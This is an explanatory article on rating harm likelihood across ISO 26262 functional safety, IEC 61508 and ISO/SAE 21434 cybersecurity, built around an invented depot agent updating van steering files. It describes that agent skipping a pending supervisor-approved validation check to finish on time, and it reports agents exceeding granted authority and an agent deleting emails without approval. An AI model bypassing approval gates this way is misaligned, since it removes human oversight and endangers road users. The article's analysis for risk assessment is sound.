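# Rating the Likelihood of Harm from Random Faults, Deliberate Attacks and AI Agents' Choices

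## One dangerous outcome with three kinds of cause

A likelihood rating is a number or class that expresses how probable, frequent or easy to cause a harmful event is. Engineers pair it with a severity rating, which expresses how bad the harm would be, and use the pair to rank risks, since no organisation can deal with all its hazards at once. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposes combining the two ratings into an index for AI products. Assessors use the index to decide which hazards to control first and recalculate it after each round of fixes.

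Road vehicles have two well-developed families of ratings. One comes from functional safety, the engineering discipline that keeps malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems from causing harm. Its standard for road vehicles is ISO 26262, an adaptation of the general industrial standard IEC 61508. The other comes from automotive cybersecurity, which deals with deliberate attacks and has ISO/SAE 21434 as its standard. An AI agent, a program that carries out a task through a series of steps it selects for itself, can cause the same harm even when the hardware is sound and no attacker is involved.

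### Rates, probabilities and classes

Likelihood comes in several units, and a good deal of confusion follows from mixing them.

A rate counts events per unit of time. It suits equipment in constant use, such as a steering motor. IEC 61508 grades safety functions of this sort into four safety integrity levels. The least demanding level allows fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours of operation, and the most demanding allows fewer than one in 100 million. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling*, a chapter on the statistics behind the standard, reasonably objects to calling the strictest of these a frequency, because the systems in question generally run for far fewer hours than that, so there is nothing to count.

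A probability per demand suits equipment that is seldom needed, such as an airbag, which sits idle for years and then has to work once. NTNU and SINTEF, two Norwegian research institutions, describe a demand as a predefined state or event that requires a response from the safety function. Lundteigen and Rausand explain in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability* that for a system that seldom has to respond, engineers ask how probable it is that the system will be in a failed state when a demand arrives, while for one in constant use, they ask how often it fails. IEC 61508 suggests one demand per year as the dividing line. To convert a probability per demand into a rate, engineers also need to know how often demands arrive. A function that fails on one demand in a thousand will fail about once a century if it receives ten demands a year, and about every four days if it receives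 ten an hour.

An ordinal scale rates likelihood in ranked classes instead of numbers, though numerical ranges may define the classes. Khlaaf uses five classes (frequent, probable, occasional, remote and improbable) and combines them with four grades of severity, so that each hazard gets a label such as 2B. In one of Khlaaf's examples, a language model whose text encodes bias against some groups, "occasional" means a probability between one in a thousand and one in ten. But a team can also assign a class on judgement alone, before any failure data exist, which is much of the appeal. The drawback is that the classes give only an order, so "probable" ranks above "remote" by an unstated amount. Khlaaf describes the index as the product of probability and severity, but a number and a letter can't be multiplied, so whoever draws up the table has to decide whether a 2B outranks a 1D.

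### The delivery van

In this invented example, a parcel depot uses an AI agent to install software updates on its delivery vans overnight. Some updates include a calibration file for the power steering, in which an electric motor adds torque to the driver's own effort. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) defines calibration data as values that the software takes up as parameters after the build and that contain no executable code, so the file is a list of numbers. If the numbers are bad enough, the motor applies torque that nobody requested, and at motorway speed the van leaves its lane.

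The hazard is familiar to safety engineers. Becker, Nasser and colleagues (2018) analyzed it in *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Electric Power Steering System*, a report for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. They considered unintended sideways movement at 100 to 130 km/h in heavy traffic, judged the situation common and very difficult to control, and put the probability of the gravest injuries above 10%. Together, these ratings put the hazard at ASIL D, the strictest of ISO 26262's four automotive safety integrity levels. The causes they list also include corrupted software parameters in the steering controller, and 26 of their 798 causal factors concern an incomplete or incorrect calibration or process model.

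A milder fault, the loss of steering assistance, has occurred on real roads. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*, Tesla began sending out a firmware release on October 11, 2022 with new power steering calibration values, meant to improve the detection of unexpected assist torque. Three weeks later Tesla was recalling as many as 40,168 Model S and Model X cars because, NHTSA said, the steering could lose its assistance on rough roads or after a pothole. The remedy was another over-the-air update. Becker and colleagues rated loss of assistance at ASIL B, two levels below unwanted assistance, because they assumed the driver could still steer by hand.

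At the depot, bad numbers can reach the steering controller in three ways.

1. **A memory fault.** The file is good when it arrives, and a fault in the van's memory later alters a value. This is a random hardware failure: it comes from physical causes such as wear, at an unpredictable moment, but at a rate that engineers can measure.
2. **An attack.** Someone breaks into the update server and writes a malicious file. The intruder has followed an attack path, which ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021) defines as a "set of deliberate actions" that realises a threat. The standard expresses risk through the harm done and the attack feasibility, meaning the ease of carrying the path out.
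3. **A skipped check.** The supplier has made an honest mistake in the file, a torque limit that is far too high. The depot has a validation check that would catch it, but the check needs a supervisor's approval to run, and the request has sat unanswered since midnight. The vans leave at six. The agent's installation rights do not depend on the check, so it skips the check, installs the file and closes the job on time.

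For any one van, the severity is the same in all three cases because the torque, the road and the crash are the same. The three risks for that van can therefore differ only in likelihood. The number of vans may differ, since a memory fault affects one van while a bad file can affect the whole night's batch.

The crash in the third case requires both the supplier's mistake and the agent's shortcut, since skipping the check on a good file hurts nobody. The mistake is a systematic failure, one built in by design, specification or process, which recurs whenever its triggering conditions recur. Every van of that model that loads the file will misbehave in the same circumstances. IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure*, a drilling-industry glossary entry that reproduces an ISO definition, distinguishes systematic failures from random ones by their probability, which is 1 for a systematic failure once the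 conditions hold.

*IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* argues that software failures can be analysed statistically, because inputs may arrive by chance even when the software's response to each one is fixed. Some engineers had concluded the opposite because IEC 61508 counts all software failures as systematic. The paper's argument also applies to the depot, where defective files and stalled approvals turn up irregularly whatever the agent does about them.

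The shortcut is harder to classify. The ISO definition treats human lapses from stress, tiredness or inattention as random failures, so a drowsy technician who forgot the validation check would count as a random failure, like the memory fault. The agent did not forget the check, and its shortcut is better described as the result of a propensity, a tendency to take a given kind of action when it is able to and has the opportunity. Researchers have begun to measure propensities. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports a study from Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon in which agents exceeded the authority their users had granted in 19.2% of test runs.

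### Safety, security and intent

Engineers usually separate safety from security by intent, using "safety" for unintentional failures and "security" for malicious acts. Sun, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, find this convention in aviation, nuclear energy, chemistry, power systems and information technology. They also think the distinction is less clear for AI models, where researchers often classify plainly hostile acts, such as tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions, as safety problems.

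*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) argues that the AI field should keep safety and security distinct, using an analogy with message transmission. Noise can garble a message in transit. The sender guards against that with a checksum, a short number computed from the contents, which no longer matches if the contents have changed. An adversary can get past a checksum by altering the message and computing a new number. To guard against this, the sender needs a message authentication code, which takes a secret key to compute.

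The analogy works well for two of the causes when applied to the van. A checksum exposes the file that the memory fault altered, and an authentication code exposes the attacker's file unless the attacker has the key. The supplier's mistaken file passes both tests because it reaches the depot exactly as the supplier sent it. Only the validation check tested whether the numbers were right for the van, and the agent bypassed it.

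Lin and colleagues do cover such a case. They put misaligned objectives, roughly an AI system pursuing something other than what people meant, under safety, alongside software bugs and specification errors. They define an adversary as someone who seeks to cause harm, achieve unauthorised objectives or disrupt operations, such as a hacker, criminal organisation, state-sponsored actor or malicious insider. The depot's agent used unauthorised means to pursue an authorised objective. Their definitions therefore place the third cause under safety, which seems right as a judgement about malice.

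It is less helpful for anyone who has to assign a likelihood. The agent found the shortcut much as an attacker would have, by meeting an obstacle and having the access to get past it. If the depot closes that route, the agent may well find another, which a worn memory cell cannot do. But the agent was not looking for a bad file to install, and it might have run the check as usual if the approval had come through at one in the morning, whereas an attacker would have kept trying to do damage. *When One Task Becomes Another* (Soto, 2026) describes the general pattern, in which an agent can keep a legitimate goal and still generate workarounds that exceed its authority for the task.

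Real cases can be harder to classify than the constructed one. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, told the open-source agent OpenClaw to look through an email inbox, suggest deletions and wait for approval, but it began deleting emails without waiting. SmarterArticles suggests that the instruction was lost when the agent compressed the large inbox to fit the model's working memory, which would make the episode closer to a fault than to a choice. When Yue asked afterwards, the agent replied that it remembered the rule and had violated it. That reply is weak evidence, because a language model can produce a fluent account of its conduct without access to what caused it. The two explanations call for different repairs, even though the outcome is the same.

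Khlaaf distinguishes safety from security by the direction of harm. Safety keeps a system from harming its surroundings, and security keeps the surroundings, often hostile, from harming the system. How the third cause is classified then depends on what counts as the system. It is a safety problem if the system is the depot's whole update operation, agent included, but a security problem if the system is the van alone, because the agent then acts on the van from outside, as the attacker does.

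*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper about harms far larger than a van crash, still uses intent as the test but allows the AI system itself to be the party with bad intent. Shah and colleagues call it misalignment when the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, and they treat the AI as an adversary in such cases. When the system causes harm without realising it, they call that a mistake. The depot's agent had the information that a required check had not run, but no information that the file was defective. Because Shah and colleagues define knowing very broadly and accept that their categories overlap, the case could count as either misalignment or a mistake, and the remedies differ. For mistakes, they recommend ordinary safety engineering, such as testing. For misalignment, they add a defence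 borrowed from computer security, which treats the AI system as an untrusted insider and uses monitoring and access control.

### The rating and what depends on it

Read literally, neither vehicle standard covers the agent. ISO 26262 addresses malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems installed in the vehicle, but the agent runs at the depot. In ISO/SAE 21434, an attacker is a "person, group, or organization", which excludes a program that chooses its own steps. Back-end servers are also outside that standard's scope, although engineers may take them into account. A determined analyst could stretch either standard to cover the agent, but would still have to decide whether to rate the third cause by a failure rate per hour, a probability per update job, an ease-of-attack class, or something else.

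The answer matters because ratings determine where effort goes. ISO uses the ASIL to determine which of its requirements apply to a function, and ISO/SAE describes risk assessment as establishing the extent of a risk so that it can be treated. The depot could spend its money on memory that detects its own errors, on tighter control of the authentication keys, or on a gate outside the agent that blocks installation until the validation check has run. Soto favours the last kind of safeguard, in which the surrounding system, never the agent, decides whether a materially new action is permissible. If the third cause rates well below the other two, the depot can leave the agent's installation rights as they are and spend the money elsewhere. If it rates above them, the gate takes priority, perhaps before the agent works on another van. If the safety team and the security team each assume the other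 is responsible for the agent, neither will rate the third cause, and people reading the ranked list of risks won't be able to tell whether it was judged safe or never assessed.

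## How functional safety rates exposure and failure frequency

Safety engineers rate a steering hazard before they know how often the steering will fail. They assess a function such as steering or braking while it is still a concept, using a procedure that ISO 26262 calls hazard analysis and risk assessment. According to the consultancy Kugler Maag, analysts first list the situations in which the vehicle operates, from motorway driving to standing on a workshop jack with the engine running. They then list what could go wrong with the function at the level of the whole vehicle, regardless of the function's internal design. A hazard combined with a situation makes a hazardous event, such as headlights going out on a winding country road at night. The analysts rate each hazardous event for severity, exposure and controllability and look up the ASIL in a table. They also write a safety goal,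 which for the van's steering would be to prevent torque that nobody requested.

Throughout the procedure, analysts assume that the malfunction has happened, in this case that the motor has applied unwanted torque, and ask what would follow. According to *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020), they even ignore the system's own safety mechanisms. In *Functional Safety Considerations for Foundational Steering Systems*, Becker, Brewer and colleagues did not estimate failure probabilities because they had no specific design to assess at the concept stage.

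### The three ratings

Severity runs from S0, which means no injuries, to S3. S1 covers light or moderate injuries, S2 covers severe injuries that the victim will probably survive, and S3 covers fatal injuries and those the victim may not survive. One method in the standard uses the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which grades injuries from 1 to 6, and assigns S3 when the chance of a grade 5 or 6 injury exceeds 10%.

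Controllability, rated from C0 to C3, describes how well the people involved can still avert harm. C0 means the event is controllable in general. At C1, at least 99% of drivers or other road users can usually avoid harm, at C2 at least 90% can, and at C3 fewer than 90% can. A pedestrian, for example, may avoid harm by jumping out of the way. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* points out that these definitions don't specify which drivers make up the 90% or how often "usually" is.

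Exposure ratings run from E0, the standard's "incredible" class for extremely unlikely situations, to E4. They rate how likely it is to be in a situation where a malfunction would be dangerous, not how often the malfunction occurs. Analysts can rate exposure in two ways.

| Class | By share of operating time | By how often the situation arises |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | Not specified | Less than once a year for most drivers |
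| E2 | Under 1% | A few times a year for most drivers |
| E3 | 1% to 10% | Once a month or more for an average driver |
| E4 | Over 10% | On almost every drive |

Kugler Maag recommends rating exposure by the share of operating time for malfunctions that take effect at once, such as headlights going out. If the lights are equally likely to fail at any moment, the chance that a failure happens in the dark equals the share of driving done in the dark. For a car that runs the commonly assumed 400 hours a year, exposure class E3 covers situations that take up 4 to 40 hours.

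Rating exposure by how often a situation occurs suits malfunctions that stay hidden until the function is needed. An airbag that has failed, for example, can stay that way unnoticed until a collision. The collision lasts only a fraction of a second, but that doesn't make the failure less dangerous, so exposure is rated by how often collisions happen.

The choice of method can change the class by two levels. Suppose a driver spends ten seconds of every half-hour trip reversing out of a parking space. Reversing is then E4 by frequency, because it happens on almost every drive, but E2 by duration, because it takes up about 0.6% of the time.

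Even specialists sometimes describe exposure as though it were the frequency of the fault. *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety Analysis with Generative AI* (2024) defines it as the frequency or likelihood of the hazard. Ito (2016), in *Development of ECU Hardware for EPS Conforming to Functional Safety (ISO26262)*, a paper from the steering manufacturer JTEKT, justifies E4 by saying that power steering malfunctions occur very frequently during straight driving. Presumably this is a translation error, and Ito meant that straight driving is very frequent.

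### The ASIL table

Once analysts have the three classes, they read off the ASIL. QM, for quality management, means that the manufacturer's ordinary quality procedures are enough.

| Severity | Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E2 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E3 | QM | QM | A |
| S1 | E4 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S2 | E2 | QM | QM | A |
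| S2 | E3 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E4 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E1 | QM | QM | A |
| S3 | E2 | QM | A | B |
| S3 | E3 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E4 | B | C | D |

Adding the three class numbers reproduces the whole table. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. The rule works only when every class is at least 1, because the table has no entries for S0, E0 or C0.

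The van's unwanted torque scores S3, E4 and C3, which add up to 10 and give ASIL D. Exposure is E4 because motorway driving in heavy traffic takes up more than 10% of average driving time. Ito arrives at the same three classes. If the van instead turned less than the driver asked, at medium speed on a country road, the driver would have a better chance of recovering, so the controllability class would drop to C2 and the result to ASIL C.

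The sum works because each step in exposure or controllability stands for roughly a factor of ten, as Electronic Design infers from the examples in the standard. Adding the class numbers is therefore like adding logarithms, which multiplies the underlying quantities, and a situation that is ten times rarer gets an ASIL one level lower. Severity fits less well, because the table treats the step from S2 to S3 as a factor of ten although nobody has measured a fatal injury as ten times as bad as a severe one. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) describes severity, exposure and controllability as logarithmic ordinal scales, or ranks with a rough numerical spacing. The classes are also wide, so a situation that takes up 11% of driving time gets the same E4 as one that takes up 90%, while one at 9% gets E3.

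### How far analysts agree on exposure

A difference of one exposure class can change the ASIL by a level, so it matters whether different analysts would choose the same class. Czerny, Suchala and Runyon (2014), in *A Scenario-Based Approach to Assess Exposure for ASIL Determination*, call exposure one of the more difficult parts of the rating. They think the standard's tables of example situations can lead to exposure values that are too high or too low, because an accident typically requires several conditions at once. For example, if a malfunction is dangerous only in a sharp bend on a wet road, and each condition independently holds for 10% of driving time, both hold together for 1%.

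That correction is reasonable, but it also gives analysts a way to get a lower rating than the hazard warrants. They can divide motorway driving by weather, traffic and time of day until every slice falls below 10%, even if the malfunction would be just as dangerous in all of them. This is tempting because a lower ASIL makes development cheaper. Kugler Maag's rule of thumb that analysts can combine hazardous events with the same three ratings discourages such splitting, as does the independent review that ISO 26262 requires.

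In *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)*, Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2017) tested whether raters agree. They divided 12 people with experience of automotive safety assessment into three groups and had them rate two hazardous events for a driverless pod with a top speed of 25 km/h. In one event the pod ran into a pedestrian or cyclist, and in the other it braked without cause. The groups rated both events four times, with some changes of membership between rounds. After the second round, the researchers gave them rules for rating severity and controllability. They gave no rules for exposure because they expected every group to choose E4.

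The groups' exposure ratings differed markedly, and for the collision with a pedestrian or cyclist they differed more than the ratings of severity or controllability. The ASILs for that event ranged from A to C in the first round. In the second, two groups settled on C and the third on QM, which would have exempted the function from ISO 26262 altogether. Groups that stayed together between the second and third rounds kept their exposure ratings, but the rounds were only minutes apart, so this is weak evidence that they would have given the same ratings a month later. The study had few participants, and their task was hard because they had to rate an unfamiliar kind of vehicle from a brief description. Some asked for more information, but early hazard analyses often have to work with incomplete descriptions too.

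Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable figure in *SAFARI*, a collection of 3,000 industrial cases of unintended drive torque. After training on the definitions and on difficult examples, two engineers independently reviewed each case and agreed on about 90% of the annotations. This figure covers all the annotations, including written descriptions of the hazard, so agreement on exposure alone could be higher or lower.

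Wu and colleagues also had nine language models rate the cases. On exposure, the best model reached a macro-F1 of 0.318 (accuracy averaged over the classes, where 1 is a perfect match). A simple rule based on road type, weather and visibility scored 0.113. The engineers' exposure classes evidently do not follow from the scenario description in any simple way, and the engineers' agreement may come partly from shared rating habits.

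Shared reference data should help analysts rate exposure. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) refers them to standard exposure tables, such as those from VDA, the German automotive industry association. The tables are not binding, because manufacturers remain responsible for judging their own case and local conditions matter. Electronic Design gives the example of black ice on a bridge, which drivers are more likely to meet in Manitoba than in Florida. *Deriving a representative variant* warns that even with well-tabulated data, ratings vary between analysts and for the same analyst over time. It recommends rating pessimistically. It relies partly on Khastgir and colleagues for this, so it adds little independent evidence.

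### Failure frequency as a target

The frequency of the malfunction comes in only after the ASIL is settled, and it comes in as a limit that the design has to meet. Khlaaf's index for AI products works the other way round, with an estimate of how probable the harmful event is. In Compliance Magazine's *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics* (2016) lists the limits that ISO 26262 proposes for random hardware failures:

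| ASIL | Limit on dangerous random hardware failures | Status |
|---|---|---|
| D | Below 10⁻⁸ per hour | Required |
| C | Below 10⁻⁷ per hour | Required |
| B | Below 10⁻⁷ per hour | Recommended |
| A | None | No requirement |

The limit applies to the hazard as a whole, so the combined failure rate of all the components that could cause it must stay within the limit. Over a typical vehicle life of 9,500 hours, a steering system exactly at the ASIL D limit would produce unwanted torque in about one van in 10,500. Not all of those failures would end in a crash, since some would happen at walking pace and some drivers would recover control.

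The limit is ten times higher for ASIL C than for ASIL D but the same for B and C, so the limits do not consistently follow the factor of ten used in the ASIL table. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) also lists a limit of 10⁻⁶ per hour for ASIL A, a requirement that does not appear in In Compliance Magazine's list.

To check a design against the limit, engineers draw a fault tree, which traces a hazard back through AND and OR branches to the failures of single components. A worked example published by In Compliance Magazine analyzes the van's hazard, unintended steering assist. The chip that drives the motor's switching circuit has an estimated failure rate of 28 per billion hours, nearly three times the entire ASIL D allowance of 10. The design therefore includes a monitor that compares the motor current with what the controller commanded and cuts the power if the two don't match.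 Engineers credit the monitor with catching 90% of the chip's dangerous failures, which leaves 2.8 per billion hours. The other 25.2 cause harm only if the monitor has also failed, and the system tests the monitor's power relay at every start to make that less likely. The result depends on component data that vary widely between sources. Analysts also tend to treat failures with a common cause as independent.

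IEC 61508 builds its failure limits into the levels themselves, with separate bands for continuous operation and for operation on demand.

| Safety integrity level | Continuous operation: dangerous failures per hour | Operation on demand: probability of failure per demand |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
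| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |

ASIL D and SIL 4 are not equivalent, even though they share an upper limit of 10⁻⁸ per hour. A SIL specifies how reliably a safety function must work, whereas an ASIL grades a hazard by severity, exposure and controllability. The hardware limit is only one of the requirements that follow from an ASIL.

### Why systematic failures get no rate

At the depot, the memory fault counts towards the 10⁻⁸ allowance, but the supplier's mistaken torque limit does not. The allowance covers the combined physical failures of components, and a van in perfect condition would still load the bad file and act on it. The mistaken limit is a systematic failure, which only a change to the design or the process behind it can remove, so replacing the steering controller would not help.

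All software faults fall into this class, because software does not wear out. Given the same inputs and internal state, a program does the same thing every time. Engineers can estimate how often a type of chip fails by observing thousands of chips, but thousands of copies of one program all contain the same mistakes. Engineers also cannot count the mistakes in advance, because they would correct any they found. *SISSA* (2024) summarises ISO 26262 as saying that systematic failures are typically hard to quantify with probabilistic methods.

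The standard requires more careful development as the ASIL rises. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) explains that, for each ASIL, the standard rates each development method as highly recommended, recommended or neither. It highly recommends testing against the requirements at every level. It recommends fault injection, in which testers deliberately introduce errors to see how the software responds, for ASIL A to C and highly recommends it for D. For C and D, it also highly recommends comparing the code with the model from which engineers developed it.

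A team that follows all of this for ASIL D should leave fewer mistakes behind than a team working to ASIL B, but the standard does not quantify the difference. It also does not cover the nominal performance of a function, according to ISO's description of the concept phase. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards from a function that works as designed but is not good enough for the situation.

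### Whether software can have a failure probability

Engineers disagree about whether this refusal to assign software a probability of failure is principled or practical. In Compliance Magazine takes the stricter view that probabilistic methods cannot model systematic failures, such as those of deterministic software. Two engineers at the software company QNX write in Electronic Design, without further comment, that a software component certified to SIL 3 for continuous operation must have a probability of dangerous failure below one in ten million per hour.

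Software failures can be given a rate because they occur by chance if the inputs that trigger them do, as the statistical chapter on IEC 61508 explains. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) develops this argument for components whose behaviour comes from data, as in machine learning. Standards already set a target failure rate for the safety function as a whole, and systematic faults add to the actual rate whether or not anyone counts them. The paper therefore proposes giving the component a share of the target and arguing from its specification, testing and operation that it stays within that share. For low-risk functions, the target may be so lenient that meeting it means little, so developers should also show that they have removed faults as far as reasonably practicable.

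This seems right in principle, but the evidence is hard to obtain at the rates that matter for steering. If failures arrive at a constant rate and a system runs for n hours without a dangerous one, we can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n per hour. Showing a rate below 10⁻⁸ per hour would take 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34 years of continuous driving by a thousand vans. Changing the software or moving to roads where the inputs differ would put the relevance of those hours in doubt. Modest targets need much less evidence. About 3,000 independent demands without a failure would support a claim of less than one failure per thousand demands, provided that the test demands resemble the real ones.

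A software failure probability is meaningful, but only for a particular version used in a particular way. Testing alone can confirm it only when the permitted probability is fairly high. ASIL D software still needs rigorous development because collecting enough test data would take too long.

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) is revising IEC 61508. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the third edition, which will replace the 2010 edition. The draft of Part 7 has a rewritten annex on "proven in use" arguments, which support a safety claim with a record of past operation. Voting on that draft was due to close on November 13, 2026. In the draft of Part 1, IEC clarifies how the scope covers artificial intelligence (AI), which it classes as a software technology. IEC limits the requirements for AI to the hazard and risk analysis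 and otherwise refers readers to outside guidance.

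## How automotive cybersecurity rates the ease of an attack

The depot can estimate how often a memory chip fails, but it has no comparable figure for how often someone breaks into an update server. In the threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) procedure of ISO/SAE 21434, engineers instead rate how much effort the break-in would take, on the assumption that attackers will choose the easiest way to get the result they want. UN Regulation No. 155 makes a risk assessment of the vehicle a condition for type approval, according to Breier and Hou's *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026).

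### From assets to attack paths

Analysts start by identifying assets, the objects worth protecting, and the property of each asset that an attacker could violate, such as its confidentiality, integrity or availability. In the van example, one asset is the steering calibration file, and the property at stake is its integrity. The analysts then write a damage scenario, which describes the harm to road users, here the crash caused by the unwanted torque. A threat scenario gives the potential cause, here someone replacing the supplier's file with a malicious one.

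Analysts next rate the impact of each damage scenario as negligible, moderate, major or severe in four categories (safety, financial, operational and privacy). They derive the safety grade from ISO 26262, so the van's crash, which scored S3 there, is rated severe, the highest grade. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (Abouelnaga and Jakobs, 2023) describes an older method, EVITA, which has an extra grade for life-threatening injuries in several vehicles. On the four-grade scale, a malicious file that reaches forty vans gets the same impact rating as one that reaches a single van.

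Analysts then look for attack paths. An intruder could break into the update server, for example, or use a diagnostic tool on a parked van. Real analyses contain many more possibilities. *Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023) needed diagrams with more than 900 nodes in total to cover 21 railway use cases. Analysts rate the feasibility of each path separately, from high if it takes little effort to very low if it takes a great deal.

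When several paths lead to the same threat scenario, the standard suggests giving the scenario the highest of their ratings. If the server is easier to attack than the van's diagnostic port, locking down the port does not change the rating. Ten paths rated low still give a scenario rated low, whereas in a fault tree the rates of separate causes add up, so ten equally rare causes make a hazard about ten times as frequent as one. The rule suits a single attacker who can choose freely among the paths, but it suits the depot less well if a thief, a mechanic and a disgruntled employee each have access to a different path.

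Finally, analysts combine impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5 and decide whether to avoid, reduce, share or retain the risk. The standard does not prescribe how to rate feasibility, but its Annex G gives three example approaches, based on attack potential, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System and the attack vector.

### Attack potential

This approach comes from ISO/IEC 18045, a standard for evaluating the security of IT products. Analysts assign points to five kinds of difficulty and add them up.

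| Factor | Classes and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, up to a week 1, up to a month 4, up to six months 17, longer 19 |
| Specialist expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the item | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |

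A total of 0 to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. Elapsed time includes the time spent finding a weakness, developing the attack and using it. The window of opportunity describes what access the attacker has and for how long.

Suppose the depot's intruder needs about a month (4 points): one week to get into the server and three to work out which numbers the steering controller will accept. Getting into the server takes an expert (6). The file format is restricted information that the supplier shares with its customers (3). The window of opportunity is moderate (4), because the malicious file has to be in place between the supplier's upload and the overnight installation. The intruder also needs a steering controller on a test bench, which counts as specialised equipment (4). The total is 4 + 6 + 3 + 4 + 4 = 21, so the feasibility is low.

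Changing a single factor by one class can change that result. If any one factor were a class easier, the total would fall to 17 or 18 and the feasibility would be medium. If the elapsed time, the knowledge or the window were a class harder, the feasibility would be very low.

The total also depends on how analysts combine the steps of a path. Breaking into the server alone scores 11 points: 1 for time, 6 for expertise and 4 for the window. Preparing the file scores 14, with 4 for time, 3 for expertise, 3 for knowledge and 4 for equipment. Breier and Hou rate each factor at the level the complete path requires, which gives the 21 above. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) uses the score of the hardest step, which would give 14 and a medium rating. The software company itemis says in its glossary entry *Attack Feasibility* that efforts add up when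 an attacker has to complete every step. Adding the two scores gives 25 and a very low rating.

### Exploitability scores and attack vectors

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or CVSS, is a scheme that the IT industry uses to grade software vulnerabilities. Annex G borrows the part of it that measures how easily someone can exploit a vulnerability:

E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U

| Metric | Weights |
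|---|---|
| Attack vector (V) | Network 0.85, adjacent 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.20 |
| Attack complexity (C) | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required (P) | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
| User interaction (U) | None 0.85, required 0.62 |

Abouelnaga and Jakobs print 0.75 as the top weight for the attack vector, but this must be an error, since the formula reaches its maximum of 3.89 only with 0.85. The lowest possible score is 0.12. The bands divide the range between 0.12 and 3.89 into four nearly equal parts: very low (up to 1.05), low (1.06 to 1.99), medium (2.00 to 2.95) and high (2.96 or more).

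The depot's intruder works over the network, faces high attack complexity, starts without an account and needs no help from a user. The score is therefore 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 2.22, which is a medium rating. If the intruder first needed an ordinary user account, the score would be 1.62 and the rating low.

The attack-vector approach rates feasibility only by how close the attacker has to get. Feasibility is high for an attack over a network such as the internet, medium for one from an adjacent network such as a short-range radio link, low for one that requires local access to the device, and very low for one that requires physical contact. The depot's intruder comes in over the internet, so the feasibility is high.

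Itemis says that attack potential is usually chosen while a vehicle is still a concept, that CVSS suits the stage when engineers know of concrete vulnerabilities, and that the attack vector is enough for an early, rough assessment. This advice is sensible, but the standard does not require any of the three methods at any stage.

### The risk matrix

Annex H of the standard gives an example of a matrix for the last step.

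| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The intruder's attack has severe impact and, under the attack potential approach, low feasibility, which gives it a risk value of 3. The medium feasibility rating from CVSS would give a value of 4, and the high rating from the attack vector approach would give 5. In Breier and Hou's experience, organisations commonly reduce risks with a value of 3 or more, so the depot would act on this one whichever approach it used, though the approach might affect whether it did so first or last.

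The matrix looks much like the ASIL table, where each step in exposure represents roughly a factor of ten, but its feasibility steps have no fixed size. A path rated medium is easier to attack through than one rated low, but the scale doesn't show how many more attacks to expect.

### Physical attacks under the three approaches

Jakub Breier, who works for the electronics supplier TTControl, and Xiaolu Hou of the Slovak University of Technology applied all three approaches to attack paths that require physical access to a component. The attack-vector approach rates such paths very low by definition. The CVSS approach also rates them very low, because even with every other metric at its easiest setting, a physical path scores 8.22 × 0.20 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.91, which is below the limit of 1.05. Under both approaches, poor protection of the component therefore can't raise the rating, and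 the risk value can't exceed 2 with the example matrix.

Breier and Hou also examined ten published attacks on automotive components and protocols. All ten succeeded, but both approaches would have rated them very low because they needed physical access. In eight, the attacker obtained a secret or software shared by a whole class of units, or defeated a check that other protections depended on. The cases show that a very low rating can be wrong about attacks with wide consequences, but not how often it is wrong, because Breier and Hou chose them and included no failed attacks.

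Attack potential has the opposite weakness. Breier and Hou rated a physical attack on the check that verifies a vehicle's software at start-up or during an update. In every case, they gave expertise 6 points, knowledge 0 and equipment 4. The last column applies the example matrix for a major impact.

| Attacker | Time | Window | Total | Feasibility | Risk value |
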